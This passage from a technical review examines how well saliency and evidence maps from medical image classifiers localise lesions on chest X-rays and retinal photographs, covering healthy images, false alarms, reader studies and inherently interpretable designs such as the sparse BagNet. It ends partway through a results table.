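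Some of the gain comes from the box settings. When Statheros and colleagues allowed only one box per finding, the 224-pixel maps had an average score over eight findings of 0.261 with the fitted settings and 0.144 with the fixed thresholds from *ChestX-ray8*. The fitted settings partly undo the spreading. For nodules, the software kept only the area above 75% of the map's range and then shrank the box's width and height by 10%, while for cardiomegaly it kept everything above 5%.

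The maps themselves also seem better. On VinDr-CXR, the team fitted the same box software to the maps of an ordinary DenseNet-121 with 224-pixel images. Among 176 X-rays with a nodule or mass, the DenseNet-121 boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 on 3%, compared with 19% for CLARiTy at the same image size and 33% at 512 pixels. Image size may not explain all of the increase from 19% to 33%, because the 512-pixel version also started from the smaller version's trained weights and averaged fewer layers.

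Size still matters a great deal with finer grids. The next table pools all eight findings in the ChestX-ray14 test half, again at an IoU of 0.5.

| Reference box, share of image | Number of boxes | CLARiTy, 224 pixels | CLARiTy, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 36 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 to 1% | 38 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 1 to 2% | 75 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 2 to 5% | 108 | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| 5 to 10% | 87 | 0.287 | 0.195 |
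| 10% or more | 149 | 0.638 | 0.644 |

The high score in the last row comes mostly from enlarged hearts. CLARiTy matched all 73 of them, partly because it had learned the outline of the heart. If all 73 belong in that row, the 224-pixel version matched only about 22 of the other 76 findings, or 29%, the same as in the row above. Large findings other than enlarged hearts are still hard to box accurately.

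The finer grid is still far too coarse for microaneurysms. On a 512-pixel photograph, each cell of a 32 by 32 grid covers 16 times the area of a microaneurysm four pixels wide. Matching cell to lesion would take a 128 by 128 grid. Larger photographs would also help. Ayhan and colleagues shrank theirs to 512 pixels from originals that were mostly 1,900 to 4,800 pixels across, which discarded over 90% of the pixels.

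### Do combined maps help?

Multiplying two maps reduces spreading, because the result is bright only where both maps are. Qiu's PACE multiplies the class activation map by a map of unusual areas, which cut the median ρ on ChestX-ray14 from 5.92 to 1.40. To check that PACE did more than draw smaller boxes, Qiu raised the threshold for class activation maps until their boxes were about the same size as PACE's. PACE still located 5.0 percentage points more findings at an IoU of 0.1 and 3.8 points more at 0.5. Taking the higher of the two values at each point, which keeps anything bright in either map, was less accurate than using either map alone.

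Multiplication can also make the map too small. On CheXlocalize, the median PACE box had only 0.76 times the area of the reference box. The combined map was also less faithful to the classifier than the class activation map. Qiu covered parts of each X-ray, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and correlated those changes with the maps. The correlation was 0.22 for class activation maps and 0.15 for PACE. The lower correlation is unsurprising because half of PACE comes from a model that the classifier never uses.

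By contrast, averaging the maps of several networks extends coverage, which helps when individual maps miss lesions. But a lesion that only one of five networks marked appears at a fifth of its original brightness. The average also describes the whole group of networks, so a hospital that runs only one of them would be showing doctors evidence that its classifier may not have used.

### When a coarse or partial map is good enough

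A coarse map is often enough to direct a doctor to the right area. It can show which side of the chest an effusion is on, or narrow the search for a nodule to a few centimetres of lung, which the radiologist can examine on the full-size X-ray. It can also show that the classifier relies on a shortcut feature far from the disease.

It becomes misleading when the exact boundary matters. Measuring fluid from a region with a ρ of 2.8 would give nearly three times its true area, and a hollow map that marks only the edge would give far too small an area. A coarse map also can't separate neighbouring structures. If a chest drain passes within a centimetre or two of the trapped air, both may lie in the same cell, and the map can't show which of them the classifier relied on.

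Partial maps are most dangerous when a reader assumes that unmarked areas are healthy. A map that marks 3 of 30 microaneurysms is enough to justify referring the patient, but not to record how far the disease has spread or to compare this year's photograph with last year's. If the same network relies on different lesions the following year, the map could change even if the retina has not.

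## What do maps show on healthy images and false alarms?

Maps often highlight healthy tissue, and what this means depends on the image and the classifier's output. If the classifier correctly labels a healthy eye as healthy, a bright patch on the disease map distracts the doctor, and a blank map would be better. If the classifier wrongly flags a healthy eye, a faithful map should have a bright patch, because something in the image raised the score above the cut-off. The patch may help the doctor find the cause. If the classifier correctly labels a diseased eye as diseased, bright areas outside the lesions may be blur from a coarse grid or evidence the annotator did not mark.

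For a classifier that covers several diseases, a "healthy" image is only free of the finding in question and may show another disease. For example, the classifier can raise a false alarm for a mass on an X-ray that shows a large effusion but no mass.

### Why healthy images light up

Every map has a highest point, and rescaling the map to its own range gives that point the brightest colour, however weak the evidence. Suppose a classifier computes a class activation map of four cells, averages the cells and adds a bias of −2. The table shows its maps for two eyes, where the peak of one map is 100 times the peak of the other.

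| Cell | Diseased eye, raw value | Healthy eye, raw value | Either eye, rescaled to its own range | Healthy eye, on the diseased eye's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Top right | 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are 1.5 and −1.965, which correspond to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.12. The classifier separates the two eyes clearly, yet their maps would look the same to a doctor. Using one colour scale for all images solves the problem here, because the healthy eye's map then looks almost uniformly dark.

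Grad-CAM makes the problem worse because it drops negative values. If a healthy eye's map runs from −6 to 0.08, nearly all of it is evidence against disease, but the picture shows only the positive values, in bright red.

A shared scale helps less with gradient maps, whose values measure the score's sensitivity to each pixel rather than evidence of disease. In a linear classifier, with score S = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the gradient at pixel i is wᵢ for every image, so healthy and diseased images have the same map. Neural networks are not linear, so their gradient maps vary between images, but a large gradient on a healthy image does not necessarily mean that the classifier found signs of disease there.

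Some networks also produce a map for the class "healthy", which is harder to interpret. Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map*, contrast this task with telling cats from dogs. Each animal has distinctive features, such as its face, but a healthy retina has little that a diseased one lacks. A classifier recognises it by the absence of lesions, which has no particular location. *Leveraging Multi-Annotator Label Uncertainties as Privileged Information for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* studied a severe form of lung failure. When the classifier correctly labelled an X-ray negative, the maps highlighted the lungs as a whole and their corners. Such a map may be faithful, since ruling out the disease requires evidence from both lungs, but a doctor could easily mistake the bright areas for disease.

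### Why the usual scores miss the problem

IoU and the hit rate are informative only when the image contains a lesion. On a healthy image, the expert's region L is empty, so the IoU is 0 whether the map's region M covers one pixel or the whole image. If M is also empty, the IoU is 0/0, which is undefined. The hit rate counts only findings, so it excludes healthy images.

Researchers therefore tend to leave out healthy images. All 81 photographs in the retinal comparison by Van Craenendonck and colleagues came from patients with retinopathy. Chapagai and colleagues could score localisation on only 171 of their 21,834 NIH test X-rays and 774 of the 3,000 from Hanoi. The main comparison of Grad-CAM with radiologists on CheXlocalize used only true positives, so it included no maps of false alarms.

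*Deep learning for detecting retinal detachment and discerning macular status* made maps only for true positives, and used the brightest area to draw an arrow showing patients how to position their heads before seeing an ophthalmologist. In practice, a system like this would presumably also draw an arrow for a patient with a false alarm, but the study did not examine where it would point.

The choice of threshold can also hide the difference between healthy and diseased images. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, includes maps for five X-rays that the model wrongly called abnormal. For one of the two mapping methods, only regions at or above the 70th percentile of the map's values are shown. This threshold highlights roughly 30% of any X-ray, healthy or not. Otsu's method similarly highlights part of almost any map.

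### Measures that work without a lesion

The simplest measure is the share of a healthy image that the map highlights:

Highlighted share = |M| / |Ω|

where |Ω| is the number of pixels in the image. Pixel specificity, the share of healthy pixels that the map leaves dark, is one minus this. Researchers can also count the separate highlighted regions per healthy image, or calculate the share of healthy images on which the map marks nothing, which is its specificity at the level of whole images.

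Maps can match on one of these measures and differ on another. If a method highlights 20% of the image in 10 of 100 healthy eyes and nothing in the rest, the average highlighted share is 2%, and 90% of the maps are blank. If it instead highlights 2% of every image, the average is the same, but no map is blank. For tiny lesions, pixel specificity is far too lenient, and counting highlighted regions is more informative. Three false microaneurysms of 16 pixels each on a 512-by-512-pixel photograph still give a specificity of 99.98%, although a grader who accepted them would call a healthy eye diseased.

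These measures of false alarms on healthy images all require a threshold in raw units that stays the same for every image. A method that always produces a blank map would get a perfect score, so researchers also need to report recall on diseased images at the same threshold.

A developer can avoid most bright maps on healthy images by hiding the map whenever the predicted probability is low. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights lesions only when it recommends referral for retinopathy. General practitioners at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain have used it since July 2020. Its specificity on the validation photographs was 95.92%, so about 4% of photographs without referable disease would still get a map. The share of patients without referable disease who get a map would be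 higher, because the tool normally assesses two photographs of each eye and recommends referral if either is positive.

Blanking maps does nothing about false alarms and removes maps that could have drawn attention to a missed disease. Zain and colleagues called a missed finding "attentive" if the map highlighted it and "blind" if it did not. For one of three networks, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. The heart is easy for a map to highlight, so this figure may overstate how often a map would help a doctor find what the classifier missed.

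### A map designed to stay dark on healthy eyes

Zang and colleagues built their biomarker activation map to avoid highlighting features that healthy and diseased eyes share. Their classifier uses two views of the central retina from an OCT machine, one of blood flow and one of tissue structure. It detects diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

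To explain this classifier, they trained a second network, a generator, to alter a scan until the classifier calls it non-referable. The map shows how much the generator changed each pixel:

B = blur(|G(x) − x|)

where x is the scan and G(x) is the altered version. The generator's loss has three parts:

Loss = H + M + C

H is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier assigns the altered scans a higher probability of being non-referable. M is the average change the generator makes to scans that the classifier already labels non-referable. C uses a second generator, which adds signs of disease instead of removing them, and is large if a scan that passes through both generators differs from the original.

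M penalises bright maps on healthy eyes. Standard saliency methods cannot do this because they are not trained. The sparse BagNet, a classifier with its own evidence map, also has a training penalty that favours dark maps. When Zang and colleagues left out M, C or both, the maps in their example highlighted normal blood vessels.

Zang and colleagues compared their biomarker activation map with Integrated Gradients, a variant of LRP and class activation mapping on one non-referable scan. The Integrated Gradients and class activation maps highlighted much the same areas as they did for referable disease. The LRP map was bright around the foveola, the very centre of the retina, but left too large an area dark. The biomarker activation map had a small, sharp bright spot on the foveola. Zang and colleagues explain that the centre of a healthy retina has no capillaries, so the classifier has to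 distinguish this normal gap from areas where disease has closed the capillaries. The spot may therefore be faithful to what the classifier uses, but it still means that the map is not blank for a scan without referable disease.

One scan can't show how often this happens. Zang and colleagues had 199 non-referable scans and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, so they could have measured how much of each scan was highlighted on about 40 of them. They reported numbers only for the maps' overlap with areas of closed capillaries and with fluid.

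| Method | Precision, closed capillaries | Recall, closed capillaries | Precision, fluid | Recall, fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| LRP variant | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Class activation map | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Biomarker activation map | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

On average, over 90% of the area that the standard maps highlighted on the structural view lay outside the fluid. The biomarker activation map highlighted less of the healthy tissue but also missed most of the fluid. The reference regions came from the group's own segmentation networks instead of human experts, so some of the apparent errors in the maps may be the networks' mistakes.

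### Do bright maps on healthy eyes mislead doctors?

Explanation maps may make doctors less accurate when they grade images without disease. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The ophthalmologists worked unassisted, with the model's grades, or with the grades and an Integrated Gradients map. According to Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, adding the map improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy and reduced it for patients without.

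For moderate or worse retinopathy, sensitivity was 79% without assistance, 88% with grades, and 89% with grades and a map, while specificity stayed high. So the ophthalmologists' extra mistakes on healthy eyes were probably mostly diagnoses of mild retinopathy, which a few bright specks on a map could easily suggest. The map may not be the only cause, since a review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, attributes the loss of accuracy on healthy eyes to the model's assistance in general.

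### False alarms are often not healthy images

When a classifier raises a false alarm, the image often shows another disease. In *Ocular biomarkers*, retinal experts examined 29 fundus photographs that algorithms had wrongly flagged as diabetic retinopathy. They found signs of hypertensive retinopathy, damage from high blood pressure, in 21 (72%). Six had haemorrhages or microaneurysms, and six had soft exudates. All three types of lesion also occur in diabetic retinopathy, so a faithful map would probably highlight real lesions on such photographs. A doctor who saw a haemorrhage in the highlighted area might accept the wrong diagnosis.

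Maps of false alarms can still highlight real abnormalities. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, a study of photographs that cover most of the retina, the maps highlighted abnormal findings on false positives as well as true positives. Zain and colleagues examined chest X-ray false alarms in which the classifier had given an abnormal image the wrong label. The maps concentrated on real abnormalities more than a calculated chance level, with a pooled difference of 9.8%.

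Other false alarms come from harmless features that resemble disease, and a map can be useful in these cases. *A multimodal deep learning system to distinguish late stages of AMD* shows the map for a person without macular degeneration whom the network wrongly classified as having it. The map highlighted vessels and some spots that looked like drusen. The spots were shadows from floaters, small clumps in the gel that fills the eye, and a specialist who knew this could dismiss the diagnosis.

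Some apparent false alarms are correct. In Navarre, individual general practitioners agreed with between 23.4% and 86.6% of the tool's recommendations to refer. An ophthalmologist then reviewed a sample of the recommendations they had rejected and judged 93% of these cases referable.

### Does the map differ between right and wrong flags?

If false alarms had recognisably different maps, software could use them to warn doctors about individual errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with 303,768 decisions per network, each about one finding on one X-ray. Such a warning would be valuable because 47% to 66% of the networks' flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital group.

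A hospital has no lesion outlines for new patients, so the test needed a measure that works without them. Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which measures how concentrated a map is on the chest. It is the same ratio with which they compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP:

E = (Σ_{u in R} L(u) / Σ_{u in Ω} L(u)) / (|R| / |Ω|)

Here L(u) is the map's value at pixel u, R is the chest and Ω is the whole image. Enrichment, E, is the chest's share of the map's total divided by its share of the image's area. If the chest fills 55% of the image and contains 88% of the map's total, E is 1.6. A map with the same value everywhere has an E of 1. To define R, software found the lungs and heart on each X-ray and drew a region around them. On average, this region contained at least 96% of the area of the radiologists' marks.

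Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses in advance. They expected maps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and correct flags to have higher enrichment than wrong ones. They also expected that adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence would improve error detection at new hospitals.

The maps changed between hospitals, but not consistently. For the DenseNet-121, enrichment fell significantly for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. For the vision transformer, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others.

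Correct flags and false alarms had nearly the same enrichment. On the DenseNet-121, both medians were between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags were below 1. This is unsurprising, since a confident false alarm also needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, and a rib or a healed scar is inside the chest, like a tumour.

The next table shows how well different scores separated correct flags from wrong ones. Each number is an area under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance. The margin is the distance between the classifier's output and the cut-off, used as a measure of its confidence. The combined scores also use how closely the outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image agree.

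| Network and test images | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | Margin, mirror agreement and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Vision transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
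| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment performed close to chance for both networks at every site except for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still performed better. Adding enrichment to the combined score made little difference, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

#### Why the relation reversed between hospitals

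For the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the combined score from 0.669 to 0.646. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the combination on NIH patients. In that group, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence, so the formula gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, so this weight adjusted the score in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same change between the two sites, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

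The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, the DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 showed it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. The maps for all 195 flags had a low median enrichment of 1.33. The model also flagged an enlarged heart on 179 X-rays, and 309 showed one, so most of these flags may have been right. Their maps had a median enrichment of 1.94. Pooling the two findings makes high enrichment look like a sign of a correct flag, even if enrichment doesn't separate correct flags from wrong ones within either finding. Within single findings, the typical detection score was near chance, at 0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for Hanoi.

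A hospital could refit the formula with its own labelled X-rays. When Chapagai and colleagues did this for Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight, but the improvement of 0.009 was not significant. Confidence was more useful. Keeping the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while selecting by enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

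#### How far the result can be trusted

Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some NIH "false alarms" are probably true findings that the labels missed. Their maps would resemble those of correct flags. But label errors can't explain the whole result, because panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford images, and enrichment was no better than chance there either.

Enrichment is also crude, since it measures only whether a map falls on the chest. The study doesn't rule out that some finer feature of a map, or a radiologist's judgement of it, could identify false alarms.

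Among findings that the DenseNet-121 did not flag, the missed ones tended to have more concentrated maps, and so higher enrichment, than those that were truly absent. In a random pair of one missed and one absent finding, the missed one had the higher enrichment 65% to 78% of the time, depending on the site. Most of the missed findings fell just below the cut-off, and the margin already identified them about as well as enrichment did, or better. A hospital that blanks maps below the cut-off could therefore still alert doctors to these cases by displaying the probability.

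### Can radiologists spot false alarms from the maps?

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, asked two radiologists to judge 240 predictions by a chest X-ray classifier, half of them false alarms. The radiologists saw each prediction once with three saliency maps (a plain gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients) and once with a short video and a map of the changes it showed. In the video, a second network gradually removed the features behind the prediction. Each time, the radiologists rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

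Compared with the saliency maps, the video raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points. Their confidence in false alarms rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant, though the team had hoped it would fall. Cohen and colleagues conclude that false alarms were hard to detect and worry that the radiologists trusted the model too much, but they accept that some of the labels may have been wrong. The radiologists never judged predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the saliency maps made false alarms more convincing.

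The results for masses were better. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report of the same experiment, gives a rise of 0.25 points for correct predictions and a fall of 0.15 for false alarms. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. In the video, the port shrank as the prediction weakened, which made the mistake obvious. A saliency map could at best have highlighted the port, leaving the radiologist to work out whether the highlight referred to the port or to the lung behind it.

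## Do classifiers built to show local evidence localise lesions better?

Classifiers built to show local evidence usually localise lesions better on retinal images, where most of the areas their maps mark contain a lesion. These classifiers assess an image in small pieces and average the results, so the evidence map shows exactly which pieces raised the score. The advantage is smaller on chest X-rays, where the one such classifier tested against radiologists' outlines pointed to disease more often than Grad-CAM but outlined it less well.

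### How a BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced the best-known design, the BagNet. It is a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters in place of many of the usual 3 by 3 ones. A 1 by 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position without drawing on the neighbouring positions, which keeps the receptive field small. On a fundus photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the version with 33-pixel patches works like this:

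1. The network computes 2,048 numbers that describe one patch of 33 by 33 pixels.
2. It multiplies these numbers by the weights for a class and adds up the results, which gives the patch's evidence for that class.
3. It does the same every 8 pixels across and down the photograph, for roughly 60 by 60 overlapping patches.
4. It averages the values of all the patches to get the class score, and converts the scores into probabilities.

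If xᵤ is the patch at position u, f(xᵤ) its description and w the weights for the class, the value of the evidence map M at that position is

M(u) = w · f(xᵤ)

As in class activation mapping, these values average to the score, apart from the bias. But each value in a BagNet depends on a patch covering only 0.4% of the photograph, so whatever raised it must lie inside that patch. In an ordinary ResNet-50, one cell can depend on an area 427 pixels wide, or about 70% of the photograph, so a cell over healthy retina may be bright because of a haemorrhage some distance away.

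Distant patches don't interact in a BagNet, so covering two lesions that are far apart changes the score by the sum of the changes from covering each one alone. If a retina has 30 microaneurysms and the BagNet counts each as evidence of disease, covering one always lowers the score, even when the other 29 are enough for a diagnosis. But a BagNet ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

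A 33-pixel patch covers about 0.8 millimetres of retina, so a box around it is far larger than a microaneurysm and no smaller than a Grad-CAM cell on the same photograph. The BagNet's advantage is that its evidence must come from inside the box.

### The sparsity penalty

A plain BagNet produces cluttered maps, with positive and negative values all over the retina. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, addressed this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

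Loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ |M(u)|

The sum runs over every position and every class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two maps have 100 cells each. In the first, four cells have the value 5 and the rest are zero. In the second, 60 cells have the value 1 and 40 have the value −1. Both maps add up to 20, so they give the same score, but the penalty is 20λ for the first and 100λ for the second. Training therefore discourages values that cancel each other out.

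The penalty should push values in healthy regions towards zero. Normal retina appears in both healthy and diseased photographs, so nonzero values there do little to separate the two classes but still add to the loss. The penalty does not directly favour compact marks, though, because a map with 20 cells of value 1 also adds 20λ to the loss.

The team trained the network to detect retinopathy of grade 2 or above, and an ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test photographs. The share of patches with positive values that contained a lesion was 21.9% without the penalty and 79.1% with it. The ophthalmologist then rechecked the few patches that seemed wrong and judged that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. Because she rechecked only the apparent errors, the score could only rise, but retinal annotations do often leave lesions out.

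In healthy photographs, the share of nonzero values that were positive, meaning they counted towards disease, also fell from 7.8% to 0.9%. This measure ignores the size of the positive values, so a few bright spots could remain.

### Early retinopathy on 65 photographs and in outside collections

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of the sparse BagNet in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*. They trained it on 34,350 photographs to separate healthy eyes from those with any grade of retinopathy, and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50. Three ophthalmologists with 5, 9 and 14 years of experience marked lesions on 65 test photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate retinopathy.

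The team drew up to 12 boxes of 33 by 33 pixels around the brightest points of each map and calculated the share of boxes that contained a marked lesion. For comparison, they drew boxes the same way from the ResNet-50's saliency maps. They also tested both networks, without retraining, on ten outside collections, five of which had lesion outlines.

| Photographs | Number with lesion marks | Precision, sparse BagNet | Precision, Guided Backprop on ResNet-50 |
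|---|---|---|---|
| Test set from the training collection | 65 | 0.941 | 0.656 |
| IDRiD (India) | 81 | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| E-Ophtha (France) | 174 | 0.656 | 0.030 |
| FGA-DR (United Arab Emirates) | 1,740 | 0.872 | 0.336 |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland) | 84 | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| DDR (China) | 755 | 0.965 | 0.249 |

The BagNet's precision is high almost everywhere. It is lowest on E-Ophtha because the annotators marked only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a haemorrhage counts as an error. The precision on the 65 photographs is 0.941 in one part of the paper and 0.960 in another, but the difference is too small to matter.

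The size of the BagNet's lead over Guided Backprop is less certain. Guided Backprop's precision of exactly zero on 84 photographs with marked lesions is hard to believe, since even random boxes would probably hit a lesion occasionally, and the method was the best of 14 in Ayhan and colleagues' comparison. The team's procedure for extracting boxes from the Guided Backprop maps may have failed on outside photographs. The result on the 65 photographs is more plausible, and the BagNet's lead there is still large.

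Precision was 0.970 for moderate retinopathy and 0.783 for mild. A box is more likely to land on a lesion when the retina has many lesions, so the figure for mild retinopathy better indicates how the maps perform in early disease.

#### Lesions the boxes leave out

None of these figures measures the share of lesions missed. Djoumessi and colleagues chose not to measure it because they had not trained the network to detect lesions and a diagnosis does not require finding them all. That is reasonable for a tool that supports a yes-or-no decision. But with at most 12 boxes per photograph, some lesions in a badly affected eye will go unmarked, and the sparsity penalty also pushes the network towards responding to only a few.

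### Did the boxes help ophthalmologists?

The same team asked six ophthalmologists to decide whether photographs showed retinopathy. Each did this unaided, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and then with boxes as well. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 of healthy eyes, 20 of mild retinopathy and 20 of moderate retinopathy. The team chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on a quarter of each group.

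| | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The clearest benefit of the boxes was speed. They saved about four seconds per photograph compared with the prediction alone, presumably because the ophthalmologists knew where to look first. The ophthalmologists were no faster on the second task than on the first, which suggests that practice did not contribute, even if the tasks always came in the same order.

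The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. Most of the improvement came with the prediction, and the boxes added only 2.8 percentage points. For mild retinopathy the boxes added 11.6 points, as one would hope from a map that marks tiny lesions, but the difference was not statistically significant. For moderate retinopathy, neither the prediction nor the boxes had a significant effect.

The photographs were also unusually hard. Because 66.7% showed disease, answering "retinopathy" every time would have been more accurate than the unaided ophthalmologists were. The study was designed so that the network alone was right on 75%, and the ophthalmologists did only slightly better than that with its full support.

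Accuracy on healthy eyes fell by 2.5 points when the boxes appeared, which could easily be chance. This result neither confirms nor rules out Sayres and colleagues' finding that maps made doctors less accurate on healthy eyes. When the network was wrong, its help had no detectable effect on accuracy, but that comparison used only 15 photographs per task, or 90 answers, too few to rule out moderate harm.

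Three of the six ophthalmologists were authors who had also marked the lesions for the localisation test. The study also had no condition with boxes from a saliency map, so it shows that accurate boxes save time, but not that they can only come from an evidence map.

### Drusen on OCT scans

Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, built a variant called Proto-BagNet, which compares each patch of a scan with ten example patches, or prototypes. These are learned during training, five from scans with drusen and five from healthy scans. For a new scan, the network maps how closely each patch resembles each prototype, averages the five highest values in each map, and adds up the averages for each class. A doctor can therefore compare a matching patch with the prototype it resembles.

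An ophthalmologist marked drusen on 40 test scans. When the team took the five patches most similar to each disease prototype, 84% contained marked drusen. The ophthalmologist also recognised each of the five disease prototypes as a form of drusen when viewing them without any context. The team did not score any saliency method on the same scans, so the 84% cannot be compared directly with a saliency result.

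They did check that the classifier relies on the patches it marks. When they covered everything on each scan except the patches most similar to the prototypes, the area under the ROC curve was still 0.992. When they covered the disease patches as well, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average.

### Does the precision come from small patches or from the penalty?

The sparse BagNet has a smaller receptive field than an ordinary network, and it computes the class map before averaging, so that training can apply a penalty to the map. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) tests the second change without the first, using a method called SoftCAM that keeps a standard network's large receptive field. The fundus test used the same 65 photographs as the BagNet study, and the chest X-ray test used boxes around pneumonia. The table gives results for ResNet-50.

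| Map | Fundus, precision over the top 15 patches | X-ray, share of positive map value inside the boxes | X-ray, average map value inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.38 | 0.381 | 0.033 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.525 | 0.252 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| SoftCAM, sparsity penalty | 0.52 | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| SoftCAM, ridge penalty | – | 0.440 | 0.316 |

Without a penalty, SoftCAM scores almost the same as Grad-CAM. This is expected, because on a ResNet the two perform the same calculation in a different order. Turning a saliency map into an evidence map in this way does not improve localisation by itself.

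The sparsity penalty raises precision but dims the map inside the boxes, so the map covers less of the pneumonia. A ridge penalty, which sums the squares of the values, has the opposite effect. It favours broad marks because one cell of value 6 adds 36 to the penalty, while six cells of value 1 add only 6. A developer can therefore choose between a map that marks mostly diseased areas and one that covers more of the disease.

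The precision score on fundus photographs also favours sparse maps. When the number of patches rose from 15 to 30, Guided Backprop's precision fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the sparse map's stayed at 0.52. The sparse map had probably run out of positive patches, so it could not add more false positives. On another network, VGG-16, Grad-CAM and the sparse map both scored 0.65. Berens reports much larger gains on OCT scans, but the paper has identical precision figures for all five saliency methods on both networks, which looks like a copying error.

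High precision on fundus photographs appears to need both small patches and a sparsity penalty. On the same 65 photographs, boxes from the sparse BagNet, which uses small patches, had a precision of 0.941, compared with 0.52 for a sparse ResNet, though the two studies chose their patches differently. Without the penalty, only 21.9% of the BagNet's positive patches contained a lesion.

#### Attention before the map

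A BagNet cannot relate one part of the retina to another, so the hybrid model by Djoumessi and colleagues puts an attention layer between the BagNet and the evidence map. The layer divides the grid of patches into windows of 10 by 10 cells and lets the cells within each window exchange information. It does this once at full resolution and once at half resolution, then combines the results.

The map's values still average to the class score, but each value now depends on more than one patch. If neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, as in the earlier BagNet, a full-resolution window covers about 105 by 105 pixels and a half-resolution window about 185 by 185. One value can then depend on about 13% of the photograph instead of 0.4%. A cell over healthy retina could be bright because of a haemorrhage elsewhere in its window, which is the problem the BagNet was meant to solve.

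In practice, the maps still fell on lesions. On the IDRiD photographs, the sparse BagNet hybrid had the highest patch precision of the models compared, well above a vision transformer with Grad-CAM. It also beat the plain BagNet, and the team concludes that attention improves explanations. But the plain BagNet appears to have had no sparsity penalty, which could explain much of the difference.

### Chest X-rays: better pointing, worse outlines

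*MedicalPatchNet* applies the same idea to chest X-rays in a simpler way. Software cuts a 512-by-512-pixel X-ray into 64 separate squares, each 64 pixels wide, and an ordinary network (EfficientNetV2-S) scores each one on its own. The X-ray's score for each class is the average of the squares' scores. If the film is 35 centimetres wide, each square covers 4.4 by 4.4 centimetres. The software can make the map smoother by shifting the X-ray a few pixels, repeating the calculation and averaging the maps.

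The researchers trained this classifier and a standard EfficientNetV2-S on the same X-rays and compared the two models' maps on CheXlocalize. They scored the evidence map twice, once with its raw values and once with those values multiplied by the predicted probability of the finding.

| Hit rate | Evidence map, raw | Evidence map, scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
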